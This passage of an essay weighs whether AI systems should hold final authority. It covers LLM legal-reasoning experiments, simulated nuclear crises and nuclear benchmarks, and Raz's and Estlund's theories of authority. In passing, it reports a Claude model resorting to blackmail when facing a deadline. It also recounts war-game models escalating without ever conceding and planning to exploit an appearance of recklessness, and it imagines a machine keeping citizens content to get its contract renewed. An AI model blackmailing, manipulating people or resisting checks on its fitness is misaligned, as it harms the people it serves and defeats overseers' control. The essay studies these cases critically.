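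Sympathy does sway the models in some tasks. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, for the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think better of people's characters because they have been wronged. The models showed a larger effect than people do, but impressive credentials swayed them much less. A court that adopted a model because a likeable defendant had not swayed it could therefore find that the model favoured victims.

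### A car accident

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, used a much more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given to 61 federal judges, with 50 minutes each, in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. The judge must decide which state's law applies to a car accident connected with more than one American state. Wyoming uses a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. South Dakota uses a standard that tells the judge to choose the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which in this case pointed to the state where both parties lived. The researchers varied the court, the place of the accident, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

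Posner and Saran gave the same versions to GPT-5. It reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard, whereas the judges did so 52% of the time. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the results for the other models Posner and Saran tested.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
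| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Machines therefore do not automatically obey the law perfectly. Two of the models did no better than the judges, who did about as well as a coin toss. The best models will presumably keep getting such cases right, since GPT-5 is no longer new.

*OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a detailed French account of the experiment, reports that sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that emotion was the judges' problem, and something else led them away from the law. It has nonetheless become a favourite example of unemotional machines outperforming emotional judges.

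Klerman and Spamann (2021), in an earlier version of *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought*, reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. In a summary published in Lutzi (2023) under the same title, the two researchers say they found some bias towards plaintiffs in general, and that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to use the place of the accident instead, as Wyoming's rule requires. Some of the judges may therefore have thought that an injured person deserved full compensation, and some may have applied a familiar rule in the wrong state. The study's design can't fully separate these explanations, because the researchers couldn't vary the form of the law without also varying which state's law it selected.

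### Error or wisdom

Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a strict rule when it would lead to a bad decision. Posner made this point in a lecture by asking the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experienced judges depart from precedent and students don't, perhaps experience teaches people when to depart.

Experience could also teach judges that nobody will notice if they follow their sympathies. The students had spent years sitting examinations on legal rules, and may have been better at this particular task because the rules were fresh in their minds. The judges' departures from the law are not enough to decide between these readings, since GPT-4.1 departed from it slightly more often and nobody has attributed that to wisdom.

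One test is whether the judges were responding to something that could justify the departure. It is hard to see how they were in the war-crimes case. They had to decide whether to uphold the lower court's decision, and a defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether that court applied the law correctly. Aristotle's lawmaker would probably not have added an exception for likeable defendants. Nussbaum's merciful judge would consider the defendant's history, but only when sentencing. The judges in the car-accident case have a better defence, because a cap on damages can leave an injured person with bills to pay, and a judge might reasonably think the lawmakers had not intended this.

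Another test is whether the judges would defend the departure openly. Justice Brennan did so with his *Goldberg* opinion. The judges in the war-crimes experiment gave reasons that hid the defendant's influence on them, either because they were unaware of it or knew it would not pass as a reason. Either way, a losing party could not have challenged that influence on appeal, because the judges never stated it.

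Wise judges who read the same file should also tend to depart from the law in the same direction. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) describes an experiment in which 299 judges from seven countries decided a similar appeal and set a prison sentence. The researchers again varied the precedent and the defendant, and they added an "anchor", a figure that suggested a short, medium or long sentence. The precedent had barely any detectable effect, and its estimated effect was smaller than those of the defendant's irrelevant attributes and the anchor. Nobody defends being swayed by an anchor as mercy, so if judges are as open to an arbitrary number as to a defendant's character, their response to the character is less likely to be wisdom.

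*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model it tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The study treats this as a sign of accuracy, though it acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. The average is a poor benchmark for mercy, because a judge who noticed a good reason for leniency that the others had missed would count as inaccurate, and a program that always printed the average would get a perfect score. The finding does show that a defendant's sentence would depend less on luck if a model set it, which would matter a lot to a defendant who would otherwise get the harshest judge.

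On this evidence, the judges in the war-crimes case look more mistaken than wise, and those in the car-accident case look like a mixture of the two. But neither experiment included a case like that of the man with the ring, where following the letter of the law would be plainly unjust. The researchers chose legally irrelevant facts about the defendants and the drivers, so the best a decision-maker could do was ignore them. GPT-5's perfect score therefore doesn't show whether it would recognise a case in which it ought to depart from the law.

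Where the law leaves a question open, formalism can't answer it, and the models disagree sharply. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Economists and moralists have argued about this for generations, so a government that replaced its judges with one of these models would adopt one side's answer for every contract in the country.

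A judge could also read GPT-5's analysis before deciding. In the car-accident case, the analysis would have shown the judges which state's law applied, and those who had confused the two doctrines could have corrected themselves. The others would have had to depart from the law knowingly, and ideally they would have explained why. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tested this, though it would help distinguish wise departures from mistakes.

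### The officer in the bunker

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow. A satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov's job was to pass the warning to his superiors, and the country's leaders would then have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He instead reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

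Petrov had good reasons to doubt the warning. He thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The warning system was new and he didn't trust it, and the ground radars had not picked anything up. People who want to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons often tell this story as a victory for human feeling, and Petrov gave them some support when he told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had also had a funny feeling in his gut.

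Those reasons could have been enough without the feeling. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the satellites never missed a real attack, a warning would be about 100 times more likely to be false than true. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, a warning of five would be about 10,000 times more likely to be false than true. A computer could easily do this calculation, and might do it better than Petrov if it had more reliable figures than he did.

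But the warning system didn't do it, because nobody had designed it to estimate the chance that its own alarm was false. Petrov was also less confident than the arithmetic justified. He said in later interviews that he had never been certain and had thought the odds were about even. At even odds, the right choice depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other, and his dread of helping to start a war by mistake may have settled it. A designer could build that priority into a machine, but somebody would have to choose a figure for how bad a mistaken war would be, as in the ambulance example.

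Emotion can also undermine restraint. In October 1962, American ships were dropping practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain flew into a rage and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, until Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, and others calmed him down. If Orlov remembered correctly, the captain's anger nearly started a nuclear war.

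### Twenty-one simulated crises

Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so there are no real cases of a language model in the position of Petrov or his superiors, only simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

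In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions came from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and notified only that model of the change.

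At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both sides did so in 95% of them. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

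Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic weapons for an enemy's homeland. Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate, while both of GPT-5.2's were accidents, though the program was only making the model's already extreme choices more extreme.

The list also offered eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Human leaders do make concessions. The Cuban missile crisis ended after John F. Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

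GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore its threats, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. In one of these games, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then in the 19th launched a large nuclear attack that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident program turned the attack into all-out war.

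This recalls the version of Claude that turned to blackmail when it thought it had seven minutes left. GPT-5.2 may have become desperate too, or it may just have calculated that a losing player with one turn left has little to lose. Payne's results can't show whether anything like an emotion was involved, because he studied what the models wrote and did, not their activations.

Expressing doubt didn't make the models cautious either. In a game against its copy, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, yet in the same turn it escalated to threatening a strategic strike. Petrov, by contrast, acted on his doubt. After an accidental escalation, the models also sometimes planned to exploit the impression that they were reckless.

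The obvious objection to Payne's simulation is that it rewarded escalation. Every game had a winner, 86% of them by knockout, and a model could win by launching a devastating nuclear strike. In a real war of that kind, the winner's own cities would probably be in ruins too. Some scenarios told a rising power that its opportunity might never return, or warned that backing down would lose allies, and one of the two leaders was written as a risk-taker. When GPT-5.2 showed restraint, it lost. The models' use of nuclear weapons to win a game may therefore reveal little about how they would advise a president.

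The objection explains the escalation better than it explains the lack of any concessions. Over several hundred decisions, one might expect a losing model to try a small concession at least once, if only to gain time. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to give in, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The incentives to escalate were also partly realistic, since leaders in real crises worry about allies, deadlines and looking weak. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

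### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on written scenarios rather than in a game with winners. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. For each escalation scenario, a model had to recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the stakes. They asked each model every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

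The share of escalation answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 also took part in Payne's simulation, where it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. Part of the gap comes from the length of the games, which averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would have a 28% chance of using them at least once in 16 turns. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the opponents, the deadlines and the chance of winning. The same model can therefore look fairly cautious when it answers a single question and alarmingly aggressive when it plays a long game.

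The models' answers in the benchmark were also inconsistent. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and left some randomness in the models' settings, as consumer chatbots generally do. A president who asked the same question twice might therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat only the second time, for reasons unrelated to the crisis. Greater consistency did not always mean more restraint, as Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

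This seems to contradict the legal experiments, where Katz and Zamir found that models varied much less than people. The difference is probably because the legal cases gave the models a rule to follow, or at least a clear instruction. There is no rule for when to threaten a nuclear strike, so the models had to use judgement, and their answers varied widely.

The models' advice also depended on the country they were advising: in otherwise identical scenarios, the eight models recommended nuclear options an average of 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference may reflect countries' real strategies rather than bias, since some countries rely on threatening to use nuclear weapons early and the models often referred to a country's stated policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic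 strike raised the rate for three models, by up to 8 percentage points.

The multiple-choice format limits what we can conclude from the answers. When the researchers repeated some prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers. In those cases, they usually proposed a combination of the listed options or attached conditions to one, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

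### How people play

A rate of 8% or 23% is hard to interpret because Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models', and neither Payne's games nor theirs have a correct answer. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison with people by giving national-security experts and older models the same crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes in the scenario. That game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people would have been slower to use nuclear weapons.

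Older war games are more relevant to that question. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War. He found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. But Proud Prophet, a large American exercise held a few months before Petrov's false alarm, ended in a catastrophic nuclear war. Since games between people can also end this way, Payne's 21 games can't show that models are worse, particularly as no people played his version.

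Even a fair contest between people and models would not show that emotion caused any difference in their decisions. GPT-5 differs from a federal judge in what it has read, what it remembers and whether it has a career or reputation to think about, as well as in what it feels, if anything. The models in Payne's games may have refused to concede because they lacked dread, or because they had learned from a lot of writing in which concessions look like weakness. A better test would change only the emotion. For example, researchers could replay one of the crises with an open model, strengthen or weaken its "afraid" vector, and see whether it began to make concessions.

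The human side of the comparison is harder to improve, because the judges in these experiments knew that no one would go to prison because of their decisions, and players in a war game know that no one will be killed. Mercy and dread are responses to what will happen to people, so both may be much weaker in a laboratory than they were in Petrov's bunker.

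## Whether better judgement gives a right to command

Better experiments might one day show that a machine decides legal cases and nuclear crises better than any judge or president. Premise 4 of the argument for machine rule, that whoever decides better should have the final say, would still need its own defence. Many people know more than those around them but have no right to give them orders.

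A right to command is practical authority, the standing to give directives that others have a duty to follow. A doctor who diagnoses measles gives the patient a reason to believe they have it. A police officer who tells a driver to stop gives the driver a reason to stop, which should hold even if the driver thinks stopping is pointless. The doctor is a theoretical authority and the officer a practical one, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). Authority also differs from power. Literary Hub's *Parenting 101* gives the philosophers' usual example of a robber with a gun, who can make people hand over their money but can't give them a duty to do it.

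### Raz's service conception

The most influential account of how good judgement could create such a duty comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He was responding partly to Robert Paul Wolff, who argued in 1970 that every rational person has a duty to act on their own view of right and wrong. Wolff concluded that anyone who does something because an authority ordered it breaks that duty, so no government could have legitimate authority. Raz replies that people can use their own judgement to decide that someone else's is better. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes his point that it is "one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority of another".

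Raz calls his account the service conception, because an authority has to serve the people it directs. Under the first of its four parts, the dependence thesis, directives should rest on reasons that already apply to those people. A tax law, for example, should help citizens pay the fair share they ought to pay anyway. Under the second, the normal justification thesis, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably follow those reasons better by accepting A's directives as binding than by working out alone what to do.

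Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces B's own reasons for and against the action instead of being weighed alongside them. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) gives the example of a speed limit. A driver who keeps to the posted limit will probably do better in the long run than one who estimates the safe speed at every bend, so the limit should replace the driver's own estimate. Finally, the independence condition restricts authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

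### The dose and the career

Suppose Nora has epilepsy. Too little medicine leaves her with seizures and too much leaves her drowsy, so a machine reads her blood tests and seizure diary and sets her dose each week. Over 100 weeks, the machine finds the best dose 90 times. Nora alone would have found it 72 times.

| | Nora right | Nora wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 66 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Machine wrong | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |

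By the normal justification thesis, the machine has authority over Nora's dose. The table also shows why its directive should replace her estimate instead of being weighed against it. In 30 of the weeks, only one of the two is right. If Nora follows her own estimate in half of those weeks, unable to tell when it is right, she gives up about 12 of the machine's successes and gains about 3 of her own. She then takes the best dose in 81 weeks instead of 90.

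Some critics object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz responds by allowing exceptions only for clear mistakes. If the machine orders ten times the usual dose, Nora should refuse it, but she can notice an error that large without reopening the question every week.

The dependence thesis also limits the machine, because its directives have to rest on Nora's reasons. It can't cut her dose to save her insurer money, and if she would rather have one more seizure a year than spend every morning half asleep, its directives have to reflect that preference. Raz's kind of authority can also cover some people and subjects but not others. Nora's cousin, a neurologist with the same illness who sets her own dose better than the machine could, has no duty to follow it. Raz therefore doubts that states have all the authority they claim, which covers everyone and any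 subject they choose to regulate.

Now suppose the machine studies Nora's school record, temperament and savings, and orders her to train as an actuary instead of a teacher. Even if its prediction is sound and people like her usually end up happier as actuaries, it has no authority here, because the independence condition protects this kind of choice. Kirby explains that, for Raz, autonomous people partly create their own moral world, since they make some things valuable for themselves by committing to them. Teaching would be a good life for Nora partly because she chose it, and the machine can't provide that by choosing for her. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, likewise lists friends, family life and profession as matters in which people have the standing to set their own priorities. The machine can still give Nora advice, which she would be foolish to ignore.

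Medicine and careers each include decisions on both sides of the boundary. Surgery might end Nora's seizures but damage her memory, and she has strong reasons to decide for herself whether to take that risk. If she wants to be an airline pilot, her passengers' safety matters more than her freedom to choose, and a machine that judged fitness to fly better than she did could have authority to refuse her. Star and Delmas remark that Raz's statement of the independence condition is a little unclear. He doesn't say how much worse a person's own choice has to be before it stops being hers to make, so two people who accept his theory could disagree about much of what a machine may decide.

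Raz later added that an authority must be knowable to the people under it. Nora can learn whether the machine deserves her obedience by comparing her seizure diary from before and after she began to follow it. She cannot make such a comparison for careers, because she will never find out how her life as an actuary would have gone. Placani (2021) doubts that people can generally know whether Raz's conditions hold. Kirby sees a deeper difficulty in whether people must actually believe that the authority meets those conditions, since Raz's writings support both answers. If they must, anyone who sincerely doubts the machine is not bound by it. Otherwise, the machine can bind people against their own judgement, and Raz loses his answer to Wolff.

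### Clever strangers and alarm clocks

Kenneth Himma, another legal philosopher, objects to Raz that being cleverer than other people doesn't give anyone the right to tell them what to do. In *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right*, Himma (2026) argues that authority as it exists in society, whether or not it is morally justified, comes from a system of rules that already governs the people concerned. For example, a referee's decisions bind the players because the league's rules give the referee that power, which a spectator lacks even if a slow-motion replay may make the spectator right about penalties more often.

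Raz agrees with much of this about politics. In a passage that Star and Delmas quote, he says there is a strong case that no political authority is legitimate unless people already largely obey it, because one of a government's main jobs is to coordinate what people do. A perfect plan for evacuating a flooded city fails if half the drivers follow a different one. So on Raz's view, even the cleverest adviser has no political authority if nobody listens. This answers Himma's objection, but it means Raz has to give up premise 4, because deciding better is no longer enough.

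Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, also argues that only personal, rationally competent beings can issue authoritative directives. Drivers have a duty to stop at a red light, but that duty comes from the law and the people who made it. If Himma is right, a machine that isn't a person could have authority only through people, as the light does, and so couldn't hold final authority. But if a country's courts and police treated a machine's orders as binding, people would still have to live under those orders, whether or not we called this authority.

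Adams objects that Raz's account covers authority only from the side of the person who obeys. A stranger who tells a smoker in the street to stop smoking is right about the smoker's health, and the smoker would do well to comply, but a natural reply is "Just who do you think you are?" Adams concludes that it is often rational to defer to people who have no standing to demand it. To have that standing, they must also be trustworthy and accept the responsibility that comes with giving orders. It isn't obvious what a machine would have to do to accept responsibility.

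The objection philosophers have discussed most is that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason. A patient's confidence that she will recover may help her recover, but that benefit isn't evidence that she will. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that, similarly, the benefits of treating someone as an authority don't make them one. He argues that genuine authority includes accountability, so that the person who disobeys has to answer for it. One of his examples is a financial adviser whose client would grow richer by following every instruction. If the client ignores one, she may be foolish, but she hasn't wronged the adviser, who had no standing to demand obedience. Another is an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner might benefit from treating the recording as a binding order, but the clock has no authority over him.

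Raz replies that Darwall confuses having a duty with owing obedience to whoever gave the directive. For Raz, a duty is a reason that applies to people whatever they want and that replaces competing reasons. People can have such a duty without owing that obedience, and the normal justification thesis is only about the duty. Raz can say that the adviser's instructions bind only someone who wants more money, which nobody has to want, or that people should manage some of their affairs themselves even if they do it worse.

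Star and Delmas side with Raz. They think that if a man hires a life coach and then ignores the coach's order to get up at seven, others can fairly call him imprudent, even if they wouldn't blame him morally, and that this is enough for the coach to have authority. They are even willing to say that an alarm clock has authority if it reliably gets its owner to act better on reasons he already has.

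A machine could have authority in that thin sense, but this would only mean that people had very good reason to do what it directs. Governments also fine and imprison people, and whether they may do so is a separate question from whether people have a duty to obey. Even a pharmacist who is correct about Nora's dose has no right to force her to take the tablets. Raz's defence against Darwall therefore works because it claims less for authority than supporters of machine rule need.

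Thomas Christiano's example of George, adapted from one by Bernard Williams, suggests that Raz's normal justification thesis can also pick out the wrong authority. George hates the Nazis, but accepts their offer to run a chemical weapons factory because he knows he would do it worse than any other candidate. He has excellent reason to slow production, and following his employers' orders is the best way for him to do so. The thesis then implies that the Nazis have authority over him, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls perverse.

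Raz can answer this case if the dependence thesis is a condition of authority, as Kirby reads it, because the Nazis don't try to weigh George's reasons when they give him orders. But then a machine that trained itself to keep citizens contented so that they would renew its contract would have no authority over them either, however well its orders turned out. Its performance alone wouldn't show whether it was weighing citizens' reasons or just trying to get its contract renewed.

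Even if Raz can answer all these objections, his theory doesn't support final authority in the full sense, which includes the power to decide who decides. On his account, a machine has authority only while people do better by following it. If that stops being true, perhaps after a faulty update, the machine loses its authority, and people need some way to find out. They would have no way to do so if the machine made the final judgement about its own fitness.

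### Experts and bosses

Consent could supply some of the authority that good judgement alone lacks. If Nora hires a coach to study her life and give her orders, the coach has a better claim to her obedience than a stranger who has secretly gathered the same information. A country can hardly hire its ruler this way, since some citizens will always refuse. Supporters of machine rule might say that people consent tacitly by staying in the country and enjoying the benefits. Hume's standard reply is that a man carried aboard a ship against his will doesn't consent to the captain's rule by declining to jump into the sea.

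The philosopher David Estlund coined the term "epistocracy" for rule by those who know best, and he thinks democrats should take the case for it more seriously than they do. He doesn't deny that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he objects to the step from "you know better" to "you may rule", which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. The step needs a further premise about what gives experts a right to rule, and premise 4 simply asserts one.

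Estlund also thinks the premise is false, because a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, which means roughly all reasonable ones. In the ambulance example, a supporter of the program that sent all the money to the city might say that it should rule because it knows that minimising total deaths is right. A villager left at greater risk can reasonably reject that claim, so for Estlund it can't justify the program's power over her, even if it is true.

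Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reports doubts about whether this requirement rules out every kind of epistocracy, and about whether there is a principled way to decide whose views are qualified. Mulligan argues that the requirement would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government, because reasonable people object to those too. A democrat can answer that people have less reason to object to equal votes, which rank nobody above anybody else. This is a fair answer to the case for rule by graduates, but it is weaker against rule by a machine, because a machine would leave all citizens equally powerless.

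Viehoff rejects epistocracy without using Estlund's requirement. He distinguishes the claim that people have a duty to obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill offices that people already have a duty to obey for some other reason.

The claim about obedience is sometimes true. If a passenger on a plane has a heart attack and a doctor tells you how to resuscitate him, you should do it because the doctor says so, since the doctor knows what you don't. Viehoff suggests that this works only if you can recognise the expert more reliably than you could work out the right action yourself. Suppose a citizen judges 60% of public questions correctly and the best expert judges 80% correctly. If following a false expert always led to the wrong answer, the citizen would gain by deferring only if he had a better than 75% chance of picking the true one (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6).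 But false experts are sometimes right by luck. If they were right 40% of the time, the citizen would need only a better than 50% chance, which is a lower threshold than Viehoff suggests.

His point about politics still holds after this correction, because political authority also requires most citizens to recognise the *same* expert. People can agree on who is a good shoemaker because anyone can tell whether a shoe fits without knowing how to make one. But governments have to decide how to weigh competing aims, and people can check someone's record on that only by comparing it with their own considered views. Villagers looking for an expert on ambulances would tend to find that the program that favours villages has the better record, and city residents would tend to find the opposite, so each group might have good reason to defer to a different machine.

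People might instead benefit from obeying a good machine without knowing why it is good, as children do from obeying their parents. Suppose everyone follows whichever system carries the government's seal, and the seal happens to go to the best one. Viehoff expects an arrangement like this to decay. The seal is worth a great deal of money, so companies will try to win it without having the best system. Citizens who obey the seal out of habit won't notice when a worse system wins it.

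Viehoff accepts a weaker version of the claim about offices. He thinks nobody has a right to an office because of what they know, and suggests that societies could honour experts just as well with a prize. But if people already have a duty to obey whoever holds an office, they are better off when the holder is competent, even if most of them can't judge competence. A parliament could put a machine in charge of bridge contracts for this kind of reason. The duty to accept the machine's decisions would come from the law that created the office, not from the machine's skill.

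Competence would also have to be weighed against other considerations, especially equality. If people owe obedience to an office partly because they had an equal say in filling it, a more competent holder whom nobody chose could weaken the duty to obey. Voters who choose an official for four years can guess what problems are coming, but people writing a constitution can't know which abilities their country will need in a century. Handing final authority to a machine would be a long-term choice like writing a constitution, made on the evidence of what one machine does well today.

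### A people's own record

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, tests these ideas on the most favourable case for premise 4, an AI more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to such a system. He still rejects every form of epistocracy, including this one, because he thinks none gives a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, the adequate chance it needs to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

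Some popular objections to giving graduates extra votes fail against an AI ruler. Extra votes for graduates imply that everyone else is a second-class citizen, and graduates may use them to look after people like themselves. An AI ruler would put no citizen above another and belongs to no social class, although the company that trained it might have interests of its own.

Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, further argues that epistocrats have no way to identify politically competent voters. The problem is smaller with a machine, because a government could test it on thousands of past decisions before giving it any power, which no examination for voters could match. But the tests would be informative only where people agreed on the right answers. Where they disagree, Viehoff's and Estlund's objections still apply, because a citizen can accept that the machine ranks nobody above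 her and still reasonably reject the standard by which it rules. The first half of Donahue's argument therefore holds for objections about inequality between citizens, but not for every serious objection. People may also object that they can't follow a machine's reasons, which is less of a problem with human experts.

Donahue's own objection resembles Raz's independence condition, applied to a people instead of to Nora. A country that abolishes slavery or gives women the vote can be proud of having done so. If a machine had ordered the same reforms, the laws would be just as good, but the country would have done little more than obey. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* similarly argues that democracy is a process of collective decision. Even a system that could identify what citizens think wouldn't replace it, because the citizens would not have deliberated or decided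 anything together.

The comparison with Nora also reveals a weakness. If she chooses the wrong career, most of the harm falls on her. When a people chooses wrongly, much of the harm falls on those who voted against the choice or had no vote. The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 but didn't pass the act abolishing slavery in most of the empire until 1833. Suppose a machine would have done both in 1807. Britain would have lost a moral achievement, but hundreds of thousands of enslaved people would have gained up to 26 years of freedom. It would be grotesque to say they should have waited so that the British could free them unprompted.

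The value of collective achievement must therefore be one consideration among several. It matters least where the machine would prevent a grave injustice, and more where the alternatives are all tolerable, as in decisions about how to commemorate a war or how far to protect a landscape. A people might also keep some chance of achievement under a machine, through charities and campaigns, or by deciding each year whether to keep the machine. Donahue asks for an *adequate* opportunity, so a defender of his argument has to show that these opportunities would be inadequate. The argument is more convincing as a reason to leave many large decisions to citizens than as proof that a machine should never have final authority over anything.

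### Better by what standard

The discussion so far has assumed that "decides better" means something even when citizens disagree about what is good. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) doubts that it always does. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, he distinguishes questions of fact, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, from questions of judgement, such as what immigration policy a country should have. He would readily let a machine diagnose the tumour if it did so better, but he thinks immigration has "no single 'right' answer" because it depends on what a society values.

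The distinction between questions of fact and questions of value is less clear than it looks, since even a cancer test involves deciding how many false alarms are worth one extra tumour found. This supports Schneier's larger point, because if questions of value are part of questions of fact, there are fewer decisions in which accuracy alone shows that a machine did better.

Having the machine follow the public's values instead of its own may not solve the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* examines three ways to do this: collecting many people's moral judgements, rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, and training it to follow a written list of principles. The paper argues that none of them gives enough reason to think the model's answers to controversial moral questions are correct, or enough political legitimacy to act on them where reasonable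 people disagree.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose that 100 citizens rank three immigration policies, and that the machine knows every ranking perfectly.

| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | More immigration | No change | Less immigration |
| 35 | Less immigration | No change | More immigration |
| 25 | No change | Less immigration | More immigration |

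If the winner is the policy with the most first choices, more immigration wins with 40 votes. If the policy with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes go to their second choice, less immigration wins by 60 to 40. If the policies are compared in pairs, no change wins, beating more immigration by 60 to 40 and less immigration by 65 to 35. The three methods produce three different winners, so an instruction to do what the people want would not determine which policy the machine should adopt, and somebody would have to choose the counting method. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* concludes more generally that combining people's views can't bypass deep commitments about values.

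Some political decisions are better than others. As Viehoff points out, people who denied this couldn't make sense of criticising a politician or preferring one candidate to another. Famine, epidemics and defeat in war are bad by almost any standard that citizens hold, and a government that blunders into one of them has usually decided badly. Some philosophers base the state's authority on the need to achieve goals as urgent as preventing these disasters, whether or not everyone consents. If a machine could reliably prevent famines that human governments would allow, its supporters could say that it decided better without taking sides in any dispute about values.

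The reply also works for less dramatic cases. The two ambulance programs give different answers about the city and the villages, but leaving the money unspent would lead to more deaths in total than either plan, without making the area at greatest risk any safer. An option that is better by no standard and worse by at least one is a mistake. Human governments make many such mistakes through waste, corruption and inattention. A machine that caught them would be better in a sense that nearly every citizen could accept, which also goes some way towards meeting Estlund's requirement.

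People can agree that an outcome is terrible and still disagree about what to give up to avoid it. A machine that rations food to prevent a famine has to decide whether a labourer gets more than a pensioner. Nearly everyone wants their country not to lose a war, but if the surest way to win were to conscript every seventeen-year-old, some citizens would rather surrender a province. However well a machine predicted the outcome, its predictions would not show that those citizens were wrong.

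## Accountability: who answers for a decision

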